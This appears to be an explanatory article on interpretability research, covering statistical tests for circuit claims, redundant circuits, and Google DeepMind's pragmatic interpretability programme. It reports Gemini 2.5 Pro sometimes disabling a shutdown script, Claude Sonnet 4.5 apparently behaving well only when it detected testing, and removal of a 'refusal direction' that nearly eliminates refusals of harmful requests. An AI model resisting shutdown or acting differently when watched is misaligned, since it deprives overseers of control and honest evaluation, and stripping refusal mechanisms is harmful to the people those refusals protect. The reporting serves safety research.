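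"Some set of at most three heads succeeds more than 90% of the time" requires only one example. "No smaller set does" requires ruling out every smaller set. For a single set, the minimum average number of swaps needed to establish the claim is

number of swaps ≥ ln(1/α) / D

where α is the accepted risk of a false claim and D is the information each swap provides. If the set's true success rate is μ and the threshold is τ, then

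D = μ · ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) · ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

With a threshold of 90% and an accepted risk of 5%, this gives:

| True success rate | Minimum swaps, on average |
|---|---|
| 94% | 293 |
| 92% | 1,264 |
| 91% | 5,229 |

Halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the number of swaps needed. In the models that He and colleagues audited against known answers, the actual number was 3.5 to 19 times the minimum.

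They also measured how often ordinary practice goes wrong. Researchers who scored every candidate set on the same 100 prompts and took the results at face value would accept a claim that was false by half a percentage point 38% of the time, or 16% of the time with 2,000 prompts. This is the winner's curse again, since only one of many candidates has to pass by luck for a false claim to be accepted. The proposed test counts only evidence collected after a candidate has been named, so it remains valid however the researcher found the candidate. It made no such error in 3,600 audits.

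He and colleagues then registered 223 claims about language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters and confirmed 220 of them. Ruling out every individual head in a model took about 1,000 swaps, and ruling out every pair took 100,000 to 300,000. In six of 16 combinations of model and task, they established the exact size of the smallest successful set.

These guarantees cover only the chosen prompts, threshold and kind of swap. They protect against chance results, but can't show that swapping heads is the right test of a mechanism.

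### When redundancy belongs to the model

According to all these studies, good performance alone seldom identifies a single explanation. The reasons differ, and only some are facts about the model.

A high faithfulness score does not show whether a model has backup heads. GPT-2 small can still do indirect object identification (IOI) after losing its three Name Mover heads, so any method that identifies a single set of heads as essential would misdescribe the model. To check for this kind of redundancy, researchers can disable two alternative circuits in the intact model, first separately and then together. If the behaviour survives when either circuit is disabled alone but not when both are, the model has two routes to the answer.

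Many small contributions can also look like redundancy. Suppose the right answer leads by 1.9 logits, and patching any one of 12 neurons reduces the lead by 0.5. Patching any four is then enough to change the answer, so the 12 neurons can be split into three separate groups that each change it. These groups are parts of one sum, not backups for each other, and a full list of the 12 contributions describes the model better than any group of four. Yavuz's results partly fit this explanation, because adding up the neurons' separate effects predicted the effects of subsets fairly well. Chen and colleagues prove a general version for circuits. If each edge adds a roughly independent amount to the output, many different sets of edges add up to nearly the same total, and when one answer leads clearly, the model gives that answer for all of them.

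Other alternative circuits exist because the test is lenient. In IOI, a circuit only has to rank two names correctly. When Chen and colleagues used Edge Pruning with this goal, the lowest overlap between two circuits was 0.06, compared with 0.34 when the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The stricter target allowed less variation, but still far too much to single out one circuit. The earlier resampling experiments showed that noise in the search adds more variation.

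Sometimes only one explanation passes the test. He et al. tested five models with GPT-2 small's architecture, each trained from a different random starting point. In each model, exactly one pair among all 144 heads passed the 90% threshold. GPT-2 small itself needed three heads, although all six models were about equally accurate. Whether an explanation is unique therefore depends on the model, the level of detail and the standard it has to meet.

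### Demanding one explanation, or accepting several

Researchers can demand stricter tests until only one explanation remains. Méloux and colleagues think that fuller versions of causal abstraction could help, because an explanation would have to account for every state of the network and justify each part it leaves out. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would be enough, since one extra node is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. They also question whether a unique explanation is always achievable. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations that describe different underlying quantities but predict the same results.

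Researchers can instead report a set of circuits. Chen and colleagues recommend treating each circuit as one of many valid ways to do the task in the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select. This shows which edges are stable, but an edge can also recur because every run has the same bias.

On the most permissive view, an explanation only has to predict and control behaviour. Méloux and colleagues consider this view reasonable if researchers say what the explanation is for.

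Whether it matters that other circuits may be equally faithful seems to depend on the purpose of the research. Changing a behaviour takes only one intervention that works, even if others exist. But to guarantee that a model can't produce a dangerous behaviour, researchers must know every route to it, and one faithful circuit is poor evidence that they do. For a scientific claim about how a model works, reporting the alternative circuits is usually the most honest choice, because the evidence seldom supports a stronger claim.

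### Predictions the search did not optimise

An explanation becomes more credible when it correctly predicts a result that the search did not optimize for. The best predictions to test are those on which rival explanations disagree. If two XOR formulas have correctly predicted the output of every swap so far, a new swap can help choose between them only if they predict different outputs for it.

He et al. applied this idea to refusals. Earlier research suggested that a model's refusal of harmful requests depends on a single direction in the residual stream. If so, removing this direction should stop refusals, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests. Both predictions held in all five models they tested. Removing the direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 65–91% to at most 1.4%, and adding it made the models refuse 94.5–99.8% of harmless requests. This is strong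 evidence that the direction controls refusal, but it doesn't show how the model recognises a harmful request.

A prediction can also be about the effect of changing the prompt. Google DeepMind researchers studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish its task and to allow the shutdown. If this was right, a clearer prompt should fix the problem, which the researchers could test without finding a circuit. When they told the model that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

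### Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme

This example comes from *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025. The team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, and now judges its methods by whether they help with concrete problems. A project starts from a "North Star", a goal that would help make advanced AI safe. The researchers then choose a proxy task, a measurable problem in today's models where success should indicate progress towards that goal.

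The team changed course partly because of its work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, they tried to reconstruct a layer's signals more accurately with few features. The scores improved, but they couldn't say what a lower error meant for understanding the model. They learned more by trying to use the features. For example, they had expected classifiers built on the features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false. Faithfulness scores have the same weakness, since nobody knows what a rise from 0.85 to 0.90 lets a researcher do.

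Anthropic had one success with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, apparently because it detected that it was being tested. When researchers found a direction in its internal signals that represented this awareness and subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did this with only a partial understanding of the model, and their simple method worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders.

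The obvious objection is that people can game proxy tasks too. Google DeepMind's team acknowledges that Goodhart's law applies, and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would pass a test full of such admissions and miss real deception. The team recommends several safeguards:

- Regularly look for ways in which the proxy could diverge from the real goal, and test on a different kind of data.
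- Change the proxy if it no longer tracks the North Star.
- Try simple methods first, such as prompting, so that a complicated one has to beat them.
- Limit open-ended exploration to a set period, ideally two weeks, and then look for a task that can validate the findings.

These are sensible habits, but they rely on researchers noticing when a proxy has stopped working. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also allows researchers to choose a proxy task after exploring, to fit what they found, which creates an opening for selection. If they try ten tasks and report the one on which their method did best, the result is subject to the same winner's curse as the best of ten circuits. They could avoid this by treating the chosen task as exploratory and registering a second one before testing the method on it.

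Critics also object to the programme's priorities. One reader argued that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their work would be useful. The team accepts that some researchers should work this way, but thinks too many already do. It also wants stronger justification for projects on small models such as GPT-2 small, because their quirks may not carry over to the most advanced systems. Much of the evidence on circuit selection comes from these small models. Such evidence can still expose faults in a test, because if a score misleads researchers about GPT-2 small, they need a good argument before trusting it on a larger model.
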